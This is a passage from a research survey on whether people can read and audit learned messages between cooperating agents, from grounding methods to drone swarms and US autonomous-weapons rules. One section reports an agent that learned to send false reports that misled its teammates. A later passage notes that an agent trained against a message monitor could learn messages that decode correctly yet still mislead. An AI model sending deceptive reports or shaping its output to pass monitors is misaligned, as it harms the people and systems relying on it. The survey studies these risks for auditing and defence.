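The methods so far constrain what an agent sends. Grupen et al. (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, constrained what it can act on. In their Concept Bottleneck Policies, one network converts the observation o into estimates ĉ of concepts that people have named in advance, such as a teammate's position. A second network then chooses the action from ĉ alone:

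π(a | o) = π_act(a | f(o)), with ĉ = f(o).

Training adds a penalty for wrong estimates, so the designer must know each concept's true value during training. The resulting agents performed as well as standard ones.

This lets an investigator change one estimate and watch the result. If changing B's estimate of A's position disrupts the team, B was relying on it. Grupen et al. report that such interventions reliably detected when agents had learned to coordinate, including in tasks that did not require coordination, and could also reveal agents that contributed little. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) suggests comparing the estimates of two agents that collided to see which one had misjudged the other's position.

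This design puts concepts inside the policy rather than in messages. A designer could extend it to communication by letting A send B only its estimates of the concepts. But if the estimates are decimals, A might send 0.91 for "blocked by debris" and 0.97 for "blocked by a door", and B could learn the difference. Rounding every estimate to yes or no would prevent this, but B would lose any real information about how sure A is.

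### Whether a label stays faithful

LangGround has the same problem to a greater degree. Its messages typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the reference sentence. If the message m and the sentence's vector r both have length 1, then m = 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a unit vector at right angles to r. The sentence accounts for 64% of the message's squared length, and the other 36% is in a direction that the sentence does not describe. The loss also does not depend on the message's length, since doubling m does not change its cosine similarity with r. A could use either that direction or the length to tell B something that never appears in the operator's translation.

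The remainder may just be noise. An investigator could check by replacing each message with the exact embedding of its sentence. If the team does equally well, the extra content was not helping. Sending actual words removes most of the room for such content, although agents could still convey something extra through word order or by staying silent. In tests by Toquebiau and colleagues, agents that used their own words did about as well as agents that sent the oracle's descriptions, so the results show no sign of a useful hidden code.

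A label can also be wrong even when similarity scores are high. Li and colleagues kept four prey positions out of training, then examined the messages agents sent about them. The published example for prey at (1, 3) gives the correct position, but the one for prey at (1, 1) gives (1, 0). The average similarity to GPT-4's messages was 0.81 for both positions. Two sentences that differ only in a coordinate can have nearly identical embeddings, yet the coordinate may be the one part a crash investigator needs. The method also has to choose from recorded sentences, so if A sees a fire and no recorded message mentions fire, the operator will get a fluent sentence about something else.

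Agents can drift from the labeled meanings of their words because any message that works earns reward. In a 2016 experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, the sender spent half of its training naming objects in photographs and the other half playing the two-picture referential game with the same 100 symbols. The pair succeeded in every game. Yet in 632 games where the sender knew the target's proper name, it used that name only 47% of the time. That is far above the 1% expected by chance, but more than half of these successes relied on some other word. Li and colleagues also found that agents failed to align their messages with English when reward had too much weight in the combined loss. Designers should therefore keep the grounding loss on until training ends, and check the labels again after any later training.

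Finally, the receiver may respond to something other than the label. Reconstruction and LangGround don't constrain how B interprets a message, so B may treat "prey at (1, 3)" as an instruction to turn right. In LangGround, B receives the average of its teammates' messages, so it may never receive A's message by itself, although the sentence describes only that message.

Few of the grounding studies intervened on messages, which is the way to test how receivers respond to them. Toquebiau and colleagues put trained agents in an empty grid and inserted messages about prey that did not exist. Agents became more likely to move north after a message that prey was north, and the same held for most directions. The effect of "west" was less clear because these agents already tended to go west without a message. Grupen and colleagues intervened on concepts instead of messages. Lo and colleagues swapped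 the agents' observations, which tests whether senders agree but not how receivers respond. Lin and colleagues observed that agents acted less randomly once a teammate had reached the goal or opened the first door. This is consistent with listening, but the evidence comes from recorded behavior rather than an intervention.

### New partners

If a code has a fixed meaning, agents from different training runs should be able to use it together, unlike the ungrounded teams that Chauhan and Bera tested. Toquebiau and colleagues tested this with groups of four hunters, ranging from groups that had trained together to groups in which each member came from a different run, with 25,000 episodes per combination. Agents that exchanged words had the highest success rate in every combination, and their success rate fell only moderately as the groups became more mixed. It fell more for agents that exchanged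 ungrounded vectors and for the small version of LangGround. Even agents with no communication channel did slightly worse when grouped with agents from other runs, so part of any drop may come from differences in how the agents move.

Li and colleagues paired two trained agents with one driven by GPT-4. Software translated the agents' messages into the nearest recorded sentence and GPT-4's replies into embeddings. The table gives the average number of steps over 24 episodes, with results for GLC from Du and colleagues.

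| Agents paired with GPT-4 | Prey, one square of vision | Prey, no vision | Bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |
| Reconstruction | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| LangGround | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| GLC | 7.9 | 14.2 | 18.7 |

The second row is the most useful comparison for LangGround. Those agents had learned to coordinate, but their messages had no connection to English, so GPT-4 in effect received random sentences. LangGround was faster in both prey tasks and slower in the bomb task. Results varied so much between episodes that none of these three differences exceeds about one and a half standard errors, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4 gained anything from the meaning of the messages.

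GPT-4 was also an unusually favorable partner. Versions of the same model had generated the sentences that the agents learned from, so the agents' messages matched its own style. A person might find "converging on prey location" less natural, or want information that those sentences never included.

### People who read and send learned messages

In an early test with people, Lazaridou and colleagues trained agents on naming and the game as described above, but used a different set of photographs in the game. They then took 298 pairs of pictures for which the receiver had chosen correctly. They showed people each pair with the English word for the sender's symbol and asked which picture was more closely related to the word. Ten people judged each pair, and 68% of the answers were right, compared with 50% for guessing.

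This is more impressive than it sounds, because the words seldom named what was in the pictures. People who described the targets in an earlier study had used one of the sender's 100 words for only 8% of the pairs. For example, the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people chose the right picture. But the machine receiver had been right on all of these pairs by design, so people missed almost a third of the messages that the machine could use. A word like "dolphin" would also mislead an operator if the sea was empty.

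Karten and colleagues tested people as members of a team. In the first experiment, 106 people signed up online and 76 remained after exclusions. Each played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child. The parent had to find the child within 20 steps using a token the child sent. As the child, the person chose a token to send to the agent playing the parent. Half used prototypes and half used one-hot symbols, and nobody told them what the tokens meant.

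Teams needed an average of 12.74 steps with prototypes and 13.64 with one-hot symbols, a statistically significant difference. The difference came from the rounds in which the person was the child and sent the message (13.09 steps against 14.54). When the person was the parent and had to read a token, the type of token made no significant difference, so the experiment shows only that prototypes helped people send messages. It also had no condition without messages, so we can't tell how many steps either code saved.

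The screen layout helps explain the result. It arranged the prototype buttons by their learned similarities, so they formed a rough map of the grid, and a person could guess that a button stood for places close to those of its neighbors. The one-hot buttons had the same arrangement but with the tokens shuffled, so a person had to learn each one separately. Showing the prototypes as a plain list might lose much of the benefit.

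People also responded faster as they gained experience. As senders, they sped up more with prototypes than with one-hot symbols (the correlations between round number and reaction time were −0.24 and −0.08, respectively). But Karten and colleagues did not directly observe the teams improving over the rounds. They also used reaction time to measure mental workload, and people may answer faster simply because they have become used to the screen.

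The second experiment tested how often agents should send messages. Of 142 recruits, 126 completed it. Each drove one car through the junction among five to nine agent-controlled cars. The agents in each group had trained with a different message budget.

| Message budget | Trips without a collision | Average progress | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.6% | 11.23 | 1.12 s |
| 50% | 80.1% | 11.74 | 0.98 s |
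| 30% | 79.1% | 11.57 | 1.16 s |

People did better when the agents sent fewer messages. Karten and colleagues attribute this to lower workload. The shorter reaction time of the 50% group fits that explanation, but the results of the 30% group do not, because it reacted about as slowly as the 100% group and still had more success. The evidence for the difference in success is also weaker than its p-value of 0.026 suggests, because the test treated 2,408 trips as independent even though each person made about 19 of them.

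In this experiment, software converted the agents' messages into warning triangles on the squares where another car was likely to be, so participants never saw the tokens. The software also handled each participant's own messages. The result is therefore about how often to update such a display.

The more recent studies by Li and by Du used GPT-4 in place of human partners, and Toquebiau and colleagues inserted messages by hand without recruiting participants. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) studies communication in the opposite direction, from written instructions to agents. Agents trained with language changed their strategy after 70% to 72% of text updates about the mission, compared with about 50% for agents trained without it. These figures measure how well agents follow text, not how well people understand the agents.

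### Reading, predicting and working together

Someone who can read an agent's messages may still be unable to predict what it will do. In the traffic task, Karten and colleagues found that a car sent the same prototype whether it was about to move forward or brake. A person who knew what every prototype meant would know roughly where the car was, but not whether the next square would be free. Karten and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people saw explanations of a game-playing agent's choices, such as which parts of the screen mattered, but predicted its next action no better than chance.

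A designer can make an agent's next move easier to predict by changing what its messages are trained to describe. Li and colleagues matched sentences to both the observation and the action, so "moving down from (0, 3)" gives a position and a move. The oracle of Toquebiau and colleagues described only what the sender saw, so a reader would have to infer the action. To test prediction directly, researchers could pause a flight, show people the latest messages and ask which way B will turn. People who saw the same flight without the messages would be the baseline. The experiments by Karten and by Lazaridou did not include such a question.

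A team can also work well when nobody can read its messages. Warning triangles helped the drivers at the junction even though they hadn't learned any tokens, and GPT-4 finished the bomb task in fewer steps with agents whose messages it could not understand than with LangGround's agents. A pilot who flies alongside the drones may need only a good display and predictable partners. But someone investigating a crash has to know what A told B, and can't learn that from a high team score on the previous hundred flights.

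## Robot teams and drone swarms

Recent policies for drone teams use learned messages like those described so far. Fan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment*, trained simulated drones to serve as flying radio relays for moving users on the ground. In the main test, five drones had to keep ten users in range within a square 100 meters wide. Every tenth of a second, each drone does the following:

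1. It encodes its own position and velocity, which are four numbers.
2. It encodes the relative position, velocity and distance of each user it can sense, and combines these encodings using attention weights.
3. It sends the result, a list of 64 numbers, to every drone whose radio link is strong enough.
4. It weighs the messages it receives, along with its own, using a second set of attention weights, and adds them up.
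5. It uses the sum and its own observation to choose an acceleration.

With limited sensing and limited radio range, the drones covered 76% of users on average, compared with 65% without communication. They also divided the work better, with only 12% of covered users in range of more than one drone, compared with 19% without messages. The gap may overstate how much the task requires messages, because it isn't clear whether the researchers retrained the drones without messages or only switched off the channel.

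Fan and colleagues did not study what the 64 numbers mean. As with TarMAC, the attention weights would show only which neighbors a drone gave the most weight. But if the drones exchange messages only once per step, each message depends only on what the sender senses at that moment, so an analyst with the sender's network and sensor log can recompute every message and train a probe on the results.

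The learned message doesn't save space in this task. A drone that senses all ten users has 4 + 10 × 5 = 54 numbers of input, so it could send its whole input, in a form anyone could read, using fewer numbers than the 64 in the learned message. The study did not compare the learned message with sending the input directly.

### Messages with one readable half

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, designed messages that are partly readable. In their simulation, three drones with intermittent radio links map an unknown area. Each message has 1,024 numbers. Half encode the sender's estimate of the team's map, and training includes a decoder that reconstructs the map from these numbers. The other half encode the sender's status and intentions. They have no decoder, and Karakasis and Saad acknowledge that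 nothing outside the network determines what they represent. An operator could display the first half as a map but would need a probe to interpret the second.

When a drone loses contact with both partners, its network predicts the message it would have received and acts on that prediction. In the main test, each link failed at random on 30% of steps, so a drone would lose both links on about 9% of steps, and more often when the drones were far apart. An investigator who found a predicted message in a drone's memory could easily mistake it for one a partner had sent. As a precaution, the designers never let predicted messages update the drone's map.

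The drones explored 91.0% of the area with this system and 92.4% with perfect links. When the researchers replaced the predictions with zeros, coverage fell to 70.3% and the average number of collisions rose from 8.7 to 54.9. Cutting every link but apparently leaving the predictor on did less harm, with 83.4% coverage and 31.9 collisions, so a message of zeros did not work as silence here or in the ablation experiments.

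### Positions, commands and text

Other swarms use message formats that people designed. Karakasis and Saad cite mapping systems in which drones exchange their positions, map updates and the edges of the explored area. They have not yet compared their method with such systems, though they plan to. Neither of these two studies therefore shows that drones perform better with learned messages than with readable ones.

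Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Talk Less, Fly Lighter*, describe MAVLink as a typical structured protocol for drones, suitable for low-level control and fixed tasks but not for instructions that depend on context. They propose that drones send text instead. In a two-dimensional simulation, a language model on the lead drone shortened the mission instructions and passed them to the other drones, which also used language models.

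Text is readable, but it may leave out something the receiver needs. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Claude Sonnet 4, shortened the instructions to about 35% of their original length. With DeepSeek-V3, 94% of drones reached the target area, compared with 59% with Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may lose less. The operator can at least compare the original and shortened instructions by reading both, which is impossible with a list of 64 numbers.

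None of this establishes what military swarms transmit, because the policies described above ran only in simulation. A military swarm could use structured commands, position reports, learned vectors or a mixture, and it is still unclear which of these the swarms now in service or in public trials use. Official information about autonomous weapons is generally limited. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the US Department of Defense has been largely unforthcoming about how it applies its review process, and to which weapons. That report covers only the reviews, so it doesn't show whether any manufacturer or armed force has published its message formats.

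### An agent that sends false reports

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) studies what happens when one member of a team pursues only its own reward. The experiments used three tasks in a simulated grid world. In two, six agents had to visit as much of an area as possible, and each agent earned a point for entering a square that no agent had visited. In the third, 16 agents had to reach separate goals without occupying the same square.

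Each agent turns its view of the grid into a vector and sends it to the agents in range. The messages then spread through the network as sums. If the rows of a matrix X are the agents' messages, and S is a table with a 1 wherever two agents are in range of each other, the agents compute

X′ = Σ S^k X H_k,

where k counts the number of hops and each H_k is a matrix learned in training. Row i of SX is the sum of the messages from agent i's neighbors, and S²X adds up messages that have traveled two hops. (The actual system also rescales S.) Suppose drones A, B and C are in a line and only neighbors can communicate. After two hops, A receives the sum of C's message and its own, which has come back to it through B. Like CommNet's averages, these sums can hide who reported what, so the log has to include each message before the agents add them up.

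The researchers first trained a cooperative team. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one and trained only that agent. The table gives the average return per agent, with and without messages from the self-interested agent.

| Task | Original team | Rest of team, no messages from selfish agent | Rest of team, with its messages | Selfish agent, no messages | Selfish agent, with messages |
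|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting a whole area | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 103.7 |
| Visiting one half | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 90.9 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 37.7 |

Being able to send messages raised the selfish agent's return by 112% to 229% and lowered the other agents' returns. In the third task, the other agents lost about two thirds of their return when the selfish agent could send messages, and almost nothing when it could not.

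Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter, a network that reconstructs an agent's view from its message, to find out what the selfish agent was sending. They trained it on 50,000 samples from cooperative agents and tested it on other samples. It worked much better on the cooperative agents' messages than on the selfish agent's. In the published examples, the cooperative agents' decoded messages matched the squares they had visited, while the selfish agent's messages decoded to a false record of its visits. In the third task, the selfish agent's messages decoded to a false goal.

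The selfish agent could have been describing its view accurately in a new code, so a poor reconstruction doesn't prove by itself that a message is false. But the other agents' networks had not changed, so they still responded to messages as if they were in the old code. The researchers also trained a second interpreter on what each receiver's network produced after the exchange, to recover the receiver's estimate of where the whole team had been. The selfish agent's messages made these estimates wrong. Together with the change in returns, this is strong evidence that the false reports misled the other agents.

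The selfish agent learned to send false messages without being programmed to deceive. Its training disregarded the other agents' rewards, and false messages increased its own. When the researchers put it in a separate area, where it did not compete with the others for squares, its messages made no difference to performance.

After further training alongside the selfish agent, the cooperative agents' returns recovered to 60.8, 50.8 and 27.1, while the selfish agent's fell below what it had earned without sending messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok didn't let both sides keep adapting to each other, which they left to future work, so the result doesn't show that a team could resist an agent that kept learning.

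### Checking reports against the world

The selfish agent's messages were decodable, influenced the other agents, and were false. A decoder and a message swap could have established the first two facts. The researchers established the third by comparing the decoded messages with the true state of the grid, which is readily available in a simulator.

After a real flight, an investigator has to make two comparisons. Suppose A told B that the corridor was clear, and B then hit an obstacle. The investigator should first compare A's message with A's camera images. If the images show the obstacle, A's network produced a wrong message, as the selfish agent's did. If they show a clear corridor, the message matched the images, and the next step is to compare the images with other evidence, such as the wreckage or another drone's camera images. This second comparison could reveal a problem that the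 first would miss, such as ice on A's lens.

During a flight, the most convenient independent check on a drone's message is another drone's view of the same place. But designers usually train swarms to avoid looking at the same place twice. Karakasis and Saad subtract reward whenever two drones discover the same squares at the same time, and Fan and colleagues treat their drones' low overlap as a sign of good coordination. Overlap in coverage isn't the same as overlap in sensing, but when a swarm spreads out efficiently, there will generally be fewer places that more than one drone has seen. Designers who want to check whether messages are true may have to accept some duplicated work. Two drones with the same network may also make the same mistake, so a reading from a different kind of sensor is stronger evidence.

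### What operators can follow

If 20 drones each send 10 messages a second for 10 minutes, they produce 120,000 messages. A person reading one per second would need more than 33 hours to read them all. No operator can follow a swarm by reading every message, even with a perfect decoder, so software has to select or summarize them.

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tested how much people can take in from a much smaller group. Participants watched recorded missions of about 90 seconds in which four drones searched for a person. The screen showed a map, the drones' video and short explanations in plain English, for example that a drone was flying lower and slower because of mist. Each of 78 online workers watched one of five videos, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

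When there was one event and the drone responded correctly, everyone understood what the drone was doing and why. When two events happened at once, 64% of the online workers followed both with minimal explanations, and 48% did with detailed ones. The researchers conclude that operators should get only the information they need for an immediate decision. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only about 16 workers saw each video, so the difference amounts to two or three people and is about one standard error.

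The participants were bad at noticing the drones' mistakes. In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and started to track it. Five of the seven experienced participants believed a person was there. Online workers who watched this video answered 23% of questions about the state of the mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a video in which the drone was right. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang say that explanations made people more inclined to trust the drones, but every video included some explanation, so the study can't show what people would have believed without one.

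The participants could check each explanation against the drone's video on the screen. With a single event, more than 80% of the online workers checked the video or said they had wanted to. When two drones reported events at once in the search, only about 20% looked at both videos. A decoder that turned learned messages into fluent English would probably cause the same problem, and it would add errors of its own.

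Swarm experts mostly want to know about the swarm as a whole. In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) gave 26 experts an online questionnaire about a swarm that searches for survivors after a hurricane, then sorted their answers by topic. In one scenario, the swarm suddenly stopped, and in the other, it missed some of the survivors.

| Topic | Explanations for the failure | Questions to investigate it |
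|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the robots | 24 | 18 |
| Choice of route | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 |
| Assignment of tasks | 14 | 8 |
| Design of the system | 5 | 6 |

The most common questions were about agreement, for example how many robots had detected a casualty. Software could answer these by decoding every drone's messages and showing the operator only the count. "Seventeen of 20 drones report a blocked corridor" is far easier to absorb than 17 translated messages. But the count may be misleading if the drones influenced each other, because 16 of them may only be repeating the first one's report.

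The experts also warned that explanations could distract an operator in an emergency, and that the work of producing them grows quickly with the size of the swarm. Several worried about accuracy, because with poor radio links an explanation may describe a state the swarm has already left. One expert suggested hiding such explanations. Most respondents were researchers or students, so the survey is better evidence about how specialists debug a swarm than about what a pilot or soldier needs during a mission.

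### US rules on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on weapons that act with some autonomy. DefenseScoop reported that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. In a June letter, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Congress may add its own requirements, since a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The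 provisions below come from the 2023 text, which a revision may have changed.

Several of them bear on learned messages:

- **Auditability.** Designers must use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that is appropriate to the possible consequences of a failure or of outside interference.
- **Traceability.** Relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation.
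- **Operator understanding.** Trained operators must find the interface readily understandable. It has to give clear feedback on the system's status and make clear which actions the system will perform.
- **Testing.** Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt.
- **Monitoring.** The department's test office sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service, and the armed services must watch for changes that call for new tests.

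These provisions don't mention messages between machines, and they don't explicitly require a decoder or an intervention test. Words such as "appropriate" and "relevant" leave much to the department's judgment, so an official could reasonably decide that operators need to understand what a swarm is about to do, but not how its members coordinate.

A message log would help meet the requirements on auditability and data collection. But unlabeled vectors alone are hardly "explainable" and wouldn't help an operator during a flight. A decoder with a known error rate could help with both problems. Message swaps and false-message tests fit best under the testing requirement, especially since the directive also calls for AI that can withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

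Retraining may expose a gap in the review process. If a weapon needed senior approval, a modified version needs it again if its algorithms differ so much that they fall outside what officials approved. A retrained swarm might have the same design, mission and performance as before, so officials could judge that no new review is necessary. But the approved decoder might fail on the retrained swarm's messages, as Chauhan and Bera's decoder did on messages from other teams. It would be sensible to treat the decoder as part of the weapon's software and to retest it after every change to the swarm's learned policy.

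The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the relay drones of Fan and colleagues or the mapping drones of Karakasis and Saad. If an unarmed scout sends learned messages to an armed drone, the scout would be exempt, but its messages might count as a data source for a weapon, in which case the auditability requirement would apply to them.

### Before, during and after a flight

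Before deployment, testers have time, a simulator and full access to the networks. They can swap messages between situations, cut links and measure how often the decoder is wrong. They can also stress-test the finished team with Blumenkamp and Prorok's method, training one agent to exploit it and measuring how much worse the others perform. This comes close to the directive's idea of an adaptive adversary, and it can reveal weaknesses that random false messages would miss. But the test covers only the adversary the testers trained and the situations the simulator includes.

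Operators have much less time in flight, and false alarms are a serious problem. If a monitor wrongly flags one message in 1,000, a swarm that sends 120,000 messages in 10 minutes will produce 120 false alarms, or one every five seconds. Operators would soon ignore them. A monitor could reduce false alarms by waiting until a discrepancy lasts for several seconds, or until two drones disagree about something that affects safety, though this would also delay real alarms. It could then show the operator the relevant video next to the decoded report.

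Some checks don't need a person. A separate program on each drone could decode every outgoing message and compare it with the drone's sensor readings before sending it. This would catch a report that contradicted those readings, but not an error in the readings themselves. It would also be less reliable against an agent trained with the check in place, since that agent might learn messages that decode correctly but still mislead the receiver.

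After an incident, time matters less and the quality of the records matters more. Storage is not the obstacle. If each message consists of 64 numbers of four bytes, 120,000 messages take up about 31 megabytes. The messages of Karakasis and Saad are 16 times as long, which would still come to less than half a gigabyte. But a record of the messages isn't enough. The investigator also needs:

- what each drone sensed
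- which messages each drone received, since a message that A sent may never have reached B
- which messages a drone predicted for itself
- the exact version of the networks, including any memory they carried from one step to the next

With these records, the investigator can rerun B's decision with a different message from A. Fan's drones choose their actions partly at random, so the investigator should compare the probabilities of B's actions rather than a single choice. To find out what would have happened over the next ten seconds, the investigator would have to continue the flight in a simulator, where small errors would grow with each step.

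If B burned in the crash, its record of received messages may be gone. The investigator could read what A sent in A's log and use the distance between the drones to estimate whether the link was working, but could not be certain that B received the message. Drones could reduce this uncertainty by sending short acknowledgments for their partners to store.
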